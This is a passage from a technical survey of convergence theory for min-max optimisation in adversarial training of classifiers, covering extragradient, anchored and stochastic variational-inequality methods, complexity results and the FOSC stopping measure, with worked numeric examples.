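This multiplies the squared distance by (1 − γ²)² + γ² = 1 − γ² + γ⁴. With γ = 0.5 that is 0.8125, so the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.901 per step and falls to 35% of its starting value in ten steps. At the original point, −F is perpendicular to the direction of the solution, but at the trial point F has turned slightly, which gives −F a component of γ times the distance in the direction from the original point to the solution.

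### Extragradient

Korpelevich published the method in 1976. With P for the projection onto the feasible set Z, the updates are

wₖ = P(zₖ − γF(zₖ))

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − γF(wₖ))

The method converges if F is monotone and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for some constant L, and if γ < 1/L. (In this section L is this constant and not the loss.) The idea of the proof is easiest to see without constraints. Expanding the square gives, for any point u,

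‖zₖ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖zₖ − u‖² − 2γ⟨F(wₖ), wₖ − u⟩ − γ²‖F(zₖ)‖² + γ²‖F(wₖ) − F(zₖ)‖²

Only the last term can increase the distance to a solution. The trial point wₖ lies γ‖F(zₖ)‖ from zₖ, so the last term is at most γ⁴L²‖F(zₖ)‖², which is smaller in magnitude than the term before it when γL < 1. If u is a solution z*, then ⟨F(wₖ), wₖ − z*⟩ is non-negative by monotonicity, so each step lowers the squared distance by at least γ²(1 − γ²L²)‖F(zₖ)‖². In the game f = θδ, the inner product is zero and L = 1, which gives the factor 1 − γ² + γ⁴ again.

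Over K steps, these decreases add up to at most the initial squared distance R², so the smallest ‖F(zₖ)‖² among those steps is at most a constant times L²R²/K.

For other choices of u, the identity gives a faster rate for the average of the trial points. Dropping the last two terms, whose sum is never positive, leaves

2γ⟨F(wₖ), wₖ − u⟩ ≤ ‖zₖ − u‖² − ‖zₖ₊₁ − u‖²

Adding K of these inequalities cancels every distance on the right except the first and the last. If f is convex in θ and concave in δ, the average trial point (θ̄, δ̄) then satisfies, for every u = (θ′, δ′),

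f(θ̄, δ′) − f(θ′, δ̄) ≤ ‖z₀ − u‖²/(2γK)

The duality gap is the largest value of the left side over Z, so on a bounded set the gap falls as 1/K. In adversarial training, the robust risk of θ̄ exceeds its minimum by at most the duality gap, so a small gap means that θ̄ is nearly optimal for robust risk.

For a VI that doesn't come from a function f, the usual substitute is the largest value of ⟨F(u), z − u⟩ over u in Z. On an unbounded set both gaps can be infinite, so authors restrict u to a ball, which must contain a solution.

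Yoon and Ryu (2021) report in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that no method using only gradients can improve on a 1/K rate for the duality gap by more than a constant factor. The gap at the last iterate falls more slowly, as 1/√K in the worst case, according to a survey of these methods by Sedlmayer and colleagues. Averaging relies on convexity, so the average of a deep network's weights has no such guarantee, and rates for the last iterate are more relevant.

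### Reusing the previous gradient

Extragradient needs two evaluations of F per step. Popov's method of 1980 saves one by taking the trial step with the value from the previous trial point:

wₖ = P(zₖ − γF(wₖ₋₁))

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − γF(wₖ))

Without constraints, the two lines combine into

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − γF(wₖ) − γ(F(wₖ) − F(wₖ₋₁))

This is GDA plus a correction that assumes F will change again by as much as it just did. Machine-learning papers call it optimistic GDA or past extragradient. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Single-Call Stochastic Extra-Gradient Methods*, show that these two variants and a third, reflected gradient, produce identical iterates when there are no constraints and the step is constant. They also prove the 1/K rate for the gap of the average for all three. The proof resembles the one for extragradient, but the error term depends on the difference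 between F at two successive trial points, so part of it carries over from one step to the next. Convergence is guaranteed for step sizes γ < 1/(2L), half the range for extragradient.

In the game f = θδ, the method needs fewer gradient evaluations than extragradient. With γ = 0.5, the edge of that range, and the remembered gradient initially zero, the trial point's distance from the solution after k steps is (k + 1) × 0.707ᵏ times the starting distance. It first rises to 1.5 times the starting distance, then falls to 2% after 20 gradient evaluations, compared with 35% for extragradient after the same number.

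### Mirror-prox

Nemirovski's mirror-prox method of 2004 generalises extragradient to other ways of measuring distance. Let V(u, z) be a measure of how far u is from z. The trial point is the u in Z that minimises

γ⟨F(zₖ), u⟩ + V(u, zₖ)

and the real step minimises the same expression with F(wₖ) in place of F(zₖ). With V(u, z) = ½‖u − z‖² this is extragradient. The convergence proof has the same structure, with V replacing half the squared distance.

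For an attacker who assigns probabilities to a fixed list of m perturbations, another suitable V is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each step then multiplies the probability of perturbation j by exp(γ × its loss) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so the update needs no projection. With three equally likely perturbations, losses of 1, 2 and 3 and γ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the probabilities start equal, V is at most log m, so a long list of perturbations adds little to the bound.

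### Anchored methods

Yoon and Ryu obtain a faster rate for the last iterate by pulling every step slightly back towards the starting point z₀. The technique, called anchoring, goes back to a 1967 paper by Halpern on fixed points. Their extra anchored gradient method is

wₖ = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − γₖF(zₖ)

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − γₖF(wₖ)

The proof shows that the quantity

½γₖ(k + 1)(k + 2)‖F(zₖ)‖² + (k + 1)⟨F(zₖ), zₖ − z₀⟩

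never increases. By monotonicity, the inner product is at least −R‖F(zₖ)‖, where R is the distance from z₀ to a solution. The first term grows like k²‖F(zₖ)‖², while the second can offset at most about kR‖F(zₖ)‖. The sum can stay bounded only if ‖F(zₖ)‖ falls as 1/k.

With a step size that starts at 0.618/L and declines to about 0.437/L, Yoon and Ryu prove that

‖F(zₖ)‖² ≤ 27L²R²/((k + 1)(k + 2))

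This bound guarantees ‖F‖ ≤ 0.01LR after about 520 steps, while the bound for extragradient's best iterate requires 40,000 even at its most favourable step size. Yoon and Ryu also prove that no gradient method can improve on the 1/k rate by more than a constant factor. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) points out that the operator norm, unlike the duality gap, is still meaningful when f is not convex-concave.

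A better worst-case bound doesn't guarantee faster progress on a given problem. Sedlmayer and colleagues found that the pull towards z₀ slowed convergence in their experiments. Their method uses momentum instead, with one evaluation of F and one projection per step. They prove that its last iterate converges to a solution and that the gap and the natural residual fall faster than 1/k. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which allows a different hard problem for each k.

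### Strong monotonicity

If F is strongly monotone with modulus μ, even GDA converges. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 2γμ + γ²L². This factor is smallest at γ = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L². For extragradient with γ = 1/(4L), the corresponding factor is 1 − μ/(4L), by the identity above. When L/μ = 100, reducing the squared distance to 1% of its initial value takes at most about 46,000 steps of GDA or 1,840 of extragradient.

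Penalties on the weights and perturbations can provide this strong monotonicity. Smaller penalties change the original robust problem less, but they lower μ and slow convergence.

### Why mini-batch noise can break extragradient

All of these rates assume exact values of F, whereas training estimates F from a mini-batch. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, show that the noise can stop extragradient from converging even on f = θδ. They add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the θ part of F at every evaluation. If d² is the expected squared distance to the solution, one step changes it to

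(1 − γ² + γ⁴)d² + γ²(1 + γ²)σ²

In many minimisation problems, the pull towards the solution is proportional to γ and the added noise to γ², so smaller steps leave less error. Here both are proportional to γ². With a constant step γ below 1, d² settles at σ²(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²), which is 1.67σ² at γ = 0.5 and approaches σ² as γ shrinks. Under any step-size schedule, d² never falls below the smaller of σ² and its starting value.

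Hsieh and colleagues fix this by making the real step η shorter than the trial step γ. The pull is then roughly 2γη and the noise η²(1 + γ²)σ², so lowering η while keeping γ fixed lowers the remaining error. With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.05, d² settles at 0.067σ², 25 times lower than with equal steps. If both steps shrink at suitable rates, the last iterate converges for every unconstrained monotone Lipschitz problem. When F is also affine (linear plus a constant), the iterate's squared distance to the solution set falls as 1/k.

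The average iterate is less sensitive to noise than the last iterate. For an L-Lipschitz monotone operator on a bounded set of diameter D, with noise of variance at most σ², the expected gap of extragradient's average iterate after K iterations is at most a constant times LD²/K + Dσ/√K. The second term dominates when K is large, and larger batches shrink it by reducing σ.

### Using the same batch twice

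Extragradient with mini-batches can use the same batch for both evaluations of F or draw a new one for the second. Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, show that convergence can depend on this choice. Using the same batch to compute the trial point and to evaluate F there makes the second estimate biased.

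Neither version is always better. One of their examples chooses at random between two operators:

F₁(z) = az + (1 + b)Jz

F₂(z) = −az + (1 − b)Jz

Here J rotates a vector by 90°, and the average of the two operators is Jz, essentially the game f = θδ. For small γ, expanding one step gives the approximate factor by which the mean squared distance changes:

- With the same sample it is 1 + γ²(3a² − b² − 1).
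- With independent samples it is 1 + γ²(a² + b² − 1).

At a = 0.8 and b = 0, the distance grows with the same sample and shrinks with independent ones. At a = 0 and b = 1.5, the reverse happens.

On a bounded set, both versions can reach the 1/√K rate for the averaged iterate, but the same-sample version needs the operator of every individual sample to be Lipschitz. Yoon and Loizou construct a problem with bounded noise variance and a unique solution where only the average operator is Lipschitz, and the same-sample iterates never approach the solution from many starting points. Losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss and the loss of a ReLU network, don't meet the per-sample Lipschitz condition.

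### Noise that grows with the iterates

Alacaoglu and Kim (2026), in *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption*, point out that the bounded variance assumption fails even for unconstrained bilinear games, because if sample i gives Aᵢz and the average over samples is Az, the error (Aᵢ − A)z grows with z. They allow the variance to be as large as B²‖z − z₀‖² + σ² and prove that about ε⁻⁴ evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring the expected residual below ε. This matches the best earlier result for constrained problems with bounded variance. Their algorithms use growing batches, nested loops or variance reduction, and return a randomly chosen iterate.

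Growing noise is more harmful to ordinary extragradient. Yoon and Loizou show that when the trial and real steps are equal and proportional to 1/√k, both the iterates and their averages can diverge, whichever sampling rule is used. Steps that shrink faster, as k⁻ᵖ with p between ½ and 1, restore a gap rate of K^(p−1), except on an event of small probability. The two-step-size remedy still works with independent samples, but if both steps use the same sample, the iterates can diverge with probability 1.

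Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove a rate for the last iterate with one noisy evaluation per step. Their method is projected GDA with an anchor:

zₖ₊₁ = P((1 − βₖ)zₖ + βₖz₀ − γₖF̃(zₖ))

Here F̃ is the noisy estimate, βₖ shrinks as 1/k, and γₖ shrinks as k^(−3/4). The anchor is enough to stop the outward spiral of plain GDA. The proof compares the noisy iterates with those of a noiseless copy of the algorithm started from the same point, and bounds the distance between them. The expected residual falls as k^(−1/4). Two other 2026 papers had proved that rate for the gap on constrained problems, but only when the number of steps is fixed in advance. Without that condition, their rate was k^(−1/5).

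This rate is still slow, since reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. Kim and Alacaoglu improve it to k^(−1/2) with variance reduction, which evaluates the same sample at two successive points and uses the difference to correct a running estimate of F. Their method requires stronger assumptions about the samples.

The table lists the main rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. F is monotone and Lipschitz in every row.

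| Further assumptions | Method | Quantity measured | Rate after k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact F | Extragradient, past extragradient, mirror-prox | Gap of the average iterate | 1/k |
| Exact F | Extragradient, past extragradient | Gap or residual of the last iterate | 1/√k |
| Exact F | Extra anchored gradient | Operator norm of the last iterate | 1/k |
| Exact F, strongly monotone | Extragradient, past extragradient | Distance of the last iterate | Geometric |
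| Noise of bounded variance | Extragradient with independent samples, past extragradient | Gap of the average iterate | 1/√k |
| Noise of bounded variance, strongly monotone | Past extragradient | Squared distance of the last iterate | 1/k |
| Noise may grow with distance | Anchored GDA | Residual of the last iterate | 1/k^(1/4) |
| Noise may grow with distance, stronger sample assumptions | Anchored method with variance reduction | Residual of the last iterate | 1/√k |

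### Treating the two players differently

The methods above treat θ and δ alike. Shugart and Altschuler found their advantage for asymmetric methods by using GDA with "slingshot" steps, some of which are negative. In the first of each pair of steps, the minimiser moves normally and the maximiser moves backwards, so both lower f. In the second, the maximiser moves normally and the minimiser moves backwards. On f = θδ with steps of size 0.5, the point (1, 0) moves to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0). This reduces the distance to the solution from 1 to 0.75, whereas one extragradient step of the same size, which also uses two gradients, reduces it only to 0.901. With steps of size 1, the slingshot method reaches the solution exactly after two steps.

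For a quadratic f with matrix of second derivatives H, a pair of slingshot steps of size h multiplies the error by I − h²H². H² has no negative eigenvalues, so no part of the error grows when h is small enough. Shugart and Altschuler vary h from pair to pair according to the roots of Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible on an interval. For unconstrained problems, the gradient norm after T steps is at most LR/(T + 1).

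No symmetric method can match this. After T steps of any such method on a quadratic, the error is the initial error multiplied by a polynomial in the Jacobian of F. This polynomial must equal 1 at zero and be small at every possible eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian can lie anywhere in a half-disc of radius L in the complex plane, whereas those of H lie on the real interval from −L to L. It is harder to keep a polynomial small on the half-disc, so the worst-case gradient norm is at least about 2.6LR/T. With strong convexity and concavity, the slingshot error falls as exp(−Tμ/L), while a symmetric method can do no better than about exp(−0.77Tμ/L) and therefore needs at least about 1.3 times as many steps.

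These lower bounds also cover methods that adapt to the gradients they have seen. Yoon and Ryu's anchored method uses two gradients per step and has a guarantee of about 5.2LR/k after k steps. That is about 10.4LR/T for T gradients, or four times the symmetric limit. The slingshot guarantee covers only unconstrained quadratics, and Shugart and Altschuler leave general convex-concave problems open. Adversarial training restricts perturbations to a set, and clipping a backward step at the set's edge would spoil the cancellation between paired steps.

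### The cost on the adversarial objective

In adversarial training, one backpropagation gives an example's gradients with respect to both θ and δᵢ, so evaluating F requires one gradient evaluation per example. The table lists the number of gradient evaluations per example in the batch for one update.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Projections of δᵢ | Kept for the next visit to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
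| GDA | 1 | 1 | δᵢ |
| Extragradient | 2 | 2 | δᵢ |
| Past extragradient | 1 | 2 | δᵢ and its last gradient |
| Extra anchored gradient, constrained version | 2 | 2 | δᵢ and its starting value |
| K-step PGD training | K + 1 | K | Nothing |

Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball takes almost no computation, so an extragradient update requires much less computation than an update with 10-step PGD. But the VI methods have to store each perturbation between weight updates because they improve it gradually, whereas PGD searches for a damaging perturbation from scratch before each update.

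For CIFAR-10, storing one perturbation for each of the 50,000 training images takes about 154 million numbers, or 0.6 gigabytes. For 1.28 million colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, it takes about 770 gigabytes. With batches of 128, the weights also change about 390 times between two visits to a CIFAR-10 image, so the gradient that past extragradient reuses is badly out of date. Random cropping also shifts an image's pixels relative to its stored perturbation. If training discards the perturbations, the VI methods can build on earlier steps only by repeating the same batch several times, as free adversarial training does.

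Each example needs its own perturbation, which also affects the choice between the same and independent samples. If the second evaluation uses a new batch, most of its examples have not had a trial step, so the method extrapolates the weights but not most of the perturbations. Using the same batch avoids this but requires the stricter smoothness condition.

Averaging the loss over n examples also divides the gradient for each δᵢ by n, so a step size suited to the weights hardly moves the perturbations. Mirror-prox can make the steps in δ n times longer without changing F, by measuring distance with ½‖θ − θ′‖² + ‖δ − δ′‖²/(2n). The convergence proof still applies, with the Lipschitz constant measured in the matching norm. Multiplying the attacker's part of F by n instead can destroy monotonicity (see the section on variational inequalities).

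Storage is a much smaller problem in some of the linear models for which F is monotone. The rewritten robust regression needs only one number, αᵢ, for each example, and 50,000 of these take up 0.2 megabytes.

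## Convergence without monotonicity

The convergence rates for monotone problems don't generally apply to deep networks. Theorems for non-monotone problems make other assumptions, mostly about the attacker's side. They also give a weaker guarantee, that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradients are small rather than a saddle point.

### How hard the general problem is

Liu, Rafique and colleagues (2018) note in *First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems* that finding a saddle point is NP-hard in general, because minimising an arbitrary non-convex function already is. In smooth minimisation, we can settle for a point with a small gradient, and gradient descent finds one with gradient norm at most ν in about 1/ν² steps, regardless of the number of weights. Min-max problems have no similarly easy alternative in general.

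Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved this in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021). They look for a pair (θ, δ) from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving alone within a small radius. This differs from the local minimax point defined earlier, where the attacker may readjust after the defender moves. If f is smooth and the radius is small enough, such pairs always exist, and finding one is essentially the same as finding an approximate solution of the variational inequality.

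They showed that this task is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which an argument like Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. They also showed that an algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient may need a number of evaluations exponential in at least one of the dimension, the inverse accuracy and the smoothness constants.

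Their proof uses linear constraints that involve both players' variables, so one player's choice limits what the other may do. Adversarial training has no such constraints. Its feasible set is a product of one set for each player, a case the 2021 theorem left open. Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni extended PPAD-hardness to product sets, including the hypercube, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2025). Adversarial training has a set of this shape when each weight is bounded separately and each example's perturbation lies in an ℓ∞ ball. But the theorem concerns the worst smooth function on the set, and the losses of real networks may be easier.

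### Two-timescale gradient descent ascent

The problem becomes tractable if the attacker's maximization is easy. Suppose that f is strongly concave in δ with modulus μ and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant L. Every θ then has a single worst perturbation δ*(θ), and by Danskin's theorem ∇ρ(θ) = ∇θ f(θ, δ*(θ)). GDA can track δ*(θ) without computing it if the weights move slowly, because the worst perturbation moves at most κ = L/μ times as far as the weights do.

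Tapia-Riera, Castera and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Convergence of Proximal Algorithms for Weakly-convex Min-max Optimization*, give a short proof for alternating GDA, in which the perturbation responds to the new weights. Let Dₖ be the squared distance from δₖ to δ*(θₖ). With a step of 1/L for the perturbation and a small enough step η for the weights,

ρ(θ_N) ≤ ρ(θ₀) − (η/2) Σₖ ‖∇ρ(θₖ)‖² + (ηL²/2) Σₖ Dₖ

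Dₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ)) Dₖ + κ‖δ*(θₖ₊₁) − δ*(θₖ)‖²

The first inequality implies that the robust risk falls unless the tracking errors Dₖ are large. The second implies that each step removes a fixed fraction of the tracking error and adds an amount of order η². If η is of order 1/(κ²L), the tracking errors cancel only part of the decrease in robust risk, and the weights reach a point with ‖∇ρ(θ)‖ ≤ ν within about κ²L/ν² steps.

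The earlier example f = −θ² + 4θδ − 2δ², with θ and δ now ranging over all real numbers, shows why the ratio of the step sizes matters. The function is concave in θ, but its robust risk, θ², is convex. With step sizes of 0.05 for θ and 0.1 for δ, GDA's distance from the solution at (0, 0) shrinks by about 14% per step in the long run. With 0.1 for θ and 0.04 for δ, it grows by about 3.5% per step. GDA diverges whenever the step size for θ is at least twice that for δ, however small both are.

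Extragradient and optimistic GDA lose their advantage over GDA here. Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems* that all three have bounds of the same order. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inner problem | GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA | The same with noisy gradients | Fastest other methods they list (exact; noisy) |
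|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ²/ν² | κ³/ν⁴ | √κ/ν²; κ²/ν⁴ |
| Concave, bounded set | 1/ν⁶ | 1/ν⁸ | 1/ν³; 1/ν⁶ |

In the strongly concave case, no choice of step sizes brings any of the three below about κ/ν². When the inner problem is only concave, several perturbations can attain the maximum and ρ can have kinks, so the guarantee is for weights close to a point where ρ has a small subgradient. Reducing ν tenfold multiplies the bound by 100 in the strongly concave case and by a million when the inner problem is only concave.

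#### Cheng and colleagues' theorem

Cheng and colleagues published a convergence theorem in December 2025 that assumes a smooth loss and, as described earlier, unique worst perturbations and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. The PL condition allows some non-concave functions, such as −v² − 3 sin²v. Under these assumptions, simultaneous GDA with step sizes of order 1/L for the transport map and 1/(κ²L) for the weights reaches ‖∇ρ(θ)‖ ≤ ν within about κ²L/ν² steps, where the μ in κ is now the PL constant. At the same step, the gradient with respect to the map is at most ν/κ, so the pair is also an approximate stationary point of the joint problem. The theorem assumes exact expectations over the data distribution, so it does not cover mini-batch noise or finite training sets.

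In Cheng and colleagues' regression on 200 simulated points, GDA took 751 gradient evaluations, and a method that solves the inner problem at every step took 1,078. Both reached the same stationary point. The image experiments used subsets of 1,000 MNIST and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Instead of pixels, they perturbed codes of 32 or 256 numbers from a pretrained autoencoder. The gradient norms fell steadily even when the weights and the map had equal step sizes, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that only the proof may need the separation of timescales.

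#### The assumptions on a real objective

The penalised objective meets the strong concavity condition if the activations are smooth and the penalty β is large enough, but the bound worsens quickly as β approaches the threshold. For the linear classifier with w = (2, 1), the threshold is 1.25 and κ is at least β/(β − 1.25). So κ is at least 2 at β = 2.5 and at least 26 at β = 1.3, which makes κ² at least 4 and at least 676, respectively.

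Mahdavinia and colleagues sketch how to include a projection, such as the one onto the hard ball of standard adversarial training, but the curvature of the loss remains a difficulty. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions on which its scores are affine in the input. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so within each region it is convex in the perturbation. The loss is therefore not strongly concave in the perturbation on any ball, however small.

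The PL condition can fail in even simpler problems. In the one-weight regression with |r| ≤ 0.1, the weight w = 1 fits the clean input exactly, so at r = 0 the loss is at its minimum and its gradient with respect to r is zero. Under the PL condition, that gradient can be zero only at a maximum.

### Measuring how well PGD has converged

Because PGD rarely finds an exact maximum, it helps to know how far each search has got. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure they call the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, it is

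c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of ⟨g, δ′ − δ⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨g, δ⟩

The second form holds for the ℓ∞ ball, where the best δ′ is ε·sign(g). It needs only the gradient that PGD computes anyway.

FOSC is the gap function of the attacker's variational inequality (VI). For a VI with operator F, the gap function at z is the largest value of ⟨F(z), z − z′⟩ over all z′ in the feasible set. With the weights fixed, the attacker's operator is −g, and substituting it gives c(δ). FOSC is never negative, because δ′ = δ is allowed and gives a value of zero. It is zero exactly when δ solves the attacker's VI.

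For the linear classifier with w = (2, 1) and ε = 1/4, the first data point has c = 0.167 without a perturbation and c = 0 at the worst perturbation. But a low c doesn't always mean a strong attack. Multiplying the weights by ten lowers c at the unperturbed point to 0.00003, because the classifier is so confident that the gradient almost vanishes. In the one-weight regression at w = 1, c is also zero at r = 0, the least damaging perturbation.

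The same ambiguity affects methods that solve a VI by minimising a gap function. *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient* (Zhao, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) subtracts ‖z − z′‖²/(2λ) inside the maximum, which makes the gap function smooth, then applies projected gradient steps to it. These steps converge quickly near a solution under conditions that don't require a Minty solution to exist. One of the paper's examples is F(z) = −z on the interval from −1 to 1, the earlier operator for an attacker who maximises z²/2. With λ = 1, small gradient steps from any starting point between −2/3 and 2/3 lead to 0, which solves the VI but is the attacker's worst choice.

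#### Wang and colleagues' training method and theorem

On a CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues sorted PGD examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. When they varied PGD's step size during training, the most robust networks had training perturbations with FOSC concentrated near zero, while the loss distributions were almost the same in all runs. FOSC was also lowest early in training, when the attack is easy. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved final robustness.

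They therefore proposed "dynamic" training, which stops each PGD search as soon as FOSC falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold declines from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs, so early perturbations are weak and later ones are strong.

Their theorem assumes a smooth loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the ball, and a training gradient with variance at most σ². If every search ends with FOSC at most c, then after T updates

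average of E‖∇ρ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(MΔ/T) + 2L²c/μ

Here ρ is the robust risk on the training set, Δ is its initial excess over the minimum, M is the Lipschitz constant of ∇ρ, and L limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. The second term doesn't shrink with more training. By strong concavity, the perturbation is within √(c/μ) of the true maximiser, so the squared error in the weight gradient is at most L²c/μ.

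Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU and max-pooling violate the conditions of Danskin's theorem, and they cite work on very wide networks to support smoothness. They justify assuming strong concavity by the link to distributionally robust optimisation, but the concavity there comes from a quadratic penalty, and their objective has a hard ball constraint instead. No ReLU network satisfies the strong concavity assumption, by the argument about affine regions. The searches also stopped well before FOSC reached zero. Late in dynamic training, a little over 40% of the examples had FOSC below 0.1, compared with less than 30% in standard training.

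The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental results, which don't depend on it. The table shows accuracies at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The C&W attack maximises a margin instead of cross-entropy, and "curriculum" training increases the number of PGD steps over time.

| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Standard PGD | 97.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
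| | Dynamic | 98.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | Standard PGD | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Standard PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

On CIFAR-10, dynamic training raised accuracy by two to three points under PGD but by only 0.5 to 0.9 under C&W. The smaller gain suggests that some of the improvement is specific to attacks that maximize cross-entropy. Dynamic training also raised clean accuracy by six points on the small network but lowered it by two on the wide one.

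### Weakly monotone operators

Another approach limits how badly monotonicity fails. An operator is weakly monotone with constant ω if

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ −ω‖z − z′‖²

Liu and colleagues show that the operator is ω-weakly monotone exactly when f + (ω/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ and f − (ω/2)‖δ‖² is concave in δ. Any operator with Lipschitz constant L is weakly monotone with ω = L, so the operator for a network with smooth activations is weakly monotone on bounded sets.

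Their algorithm solves a sequence of easier problems. Around a centre u, it replaces F(z) with F(z) + (z − u)/γ, which is strongly monotone with modulus 1/γ − ω when γ < 1/ω. A standard method such as extragradient finds the approximate solution, which becomes the next centre. Without constraints and with exact solutions, the next centre u⁺ satisfies u⁺ = u − γF(u⁺). If z* is a Minty solution, expanding the square gives

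‖u⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖u − z*‖² − γ²‖F(u⁺)‖²

The distance to z* can't fall below zero, so ‖F‖ must drop to ν within about 1/ν² rounds. With extragradient, this takes about Lω/ν² inner iterations in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. A stochastic subgradient method needs about 1/ν⁶ but doesn't require F to be Lipschitz. For problems with kinks, the guarantee is for a point close to an approximately stationary one, because the slope of |z|, for example, has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum.

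Weak monotonicity is easy to satisfy, but the proof also assumes that a Minty solution exists, so the theorem applies only where the robust objective has a saddle point.

ReLU networks fail the weak convexity condition as well. Suppose a classifier's margin on some example is max(0, θ). The slope of the logistic loss then drops from 0 to −1/2 as θ passes zero. Adding (ω/2)θ² changes the slope smoothly and can't remove the drop, so no ω makes the loss convex. A hard ball constraint causes no problem, because the method allows any closed convex set.

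### The weak Minty condition

Jelena Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Michael Jordan relaxed the Minty condition in 2021. In the form that Alacaoglu and Kim use, an unconstrained problem satisfies the weak Minty condition with constant a ≥ 0 if it has a solution z* with

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −a‖F(z)‖² for every z

The direction −F(z) may now point away from z*, by an amount that vanishes wherever F does.

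An example is f = −½θ² + 3θδ + ½δ², which is concave in the minimizing variable θ and convex in the maximizing variable δ. Its operator is F = (−θ + 3δ, −3θ − δ), so ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = 10‖z‖². The condition therefore holds at z* = 0 with a = 0.1, and L = √10. Extragradient with equal trial and real steps moves away from 0 at every step size. With a trial step of 0.3 and a real step of 0.05, it gets about 4% closer to 0 at each iteration.

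The reason is visible in the proof. Let w = z − γF(z) be the trial point and z⁺ = z − ηF(w) the new point. Expanding the square and applying the weak Minty condition at w gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η(γ − η − 2a)‖F(w)‖² − ηγ(1 − γ²L²)‖F(z)‖²

The distance shrinks if γ ≤ 1/L and η < γ − 2a, which is possible only when a < 1/(2L). The long trial step offsets the negative term, while keeping the real step short avoids overshooting. ‖F(w)‖ falls below ν after about 1/ν² steps. Hsieh and colleagues also made the trial step longer than the real step in extragradient, to cope with noise.

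The theorem guarantees only a small ‖F‖. In the example, the iterates approach (0, 0), where δ = 0 is the least damaging response to θ = 0. If both variables range between −1 and 1, θ = 0 also happens to be the robust optimum, but we can't infer that from ‖F‖ being near zero.

For constrained problems, the condition must hold for F(z) plus any outward normal of the feasible set at z. The three stochastic methods of Alacaoglu and Kim keep the rate they have on monotone problems, but they tolerate different values of a:

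- With growing mini-batches, a method closely related to extragradient tolerates a < 1/(12L).
- With nested loops that approximate a proximal step, the limit is a < 1/L, the widest range known.
- A single-loop method with anchoring and variance reduction uses three noisy evaluations per step and tolerates a up to about 1/(16L), but needs the stricter Lipschitz condition on samples.

In the example, a = 0.1 lies within only the second of these ranges, since 1/L is about 0.32 and 1/(12L) about 0.026.

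Even a tiny problem with a hard ball constraint can violate all three limits. The only strong solution of the one-weight regression with |r| ≤ 0.1 is w ≈ 0.989, r = −0.1. At w = 1/1.1 and r = 0.1, the prediction error is zero, so F = (0.091, 0), and its inner product with the displacement from the solution is −0.0073. The weak Minty condition at this point requires a ≥ 0.88. But if the weight range includes 1, L is at least 2.36, so even the loosest of the three limits requires a to be at most 0.42.

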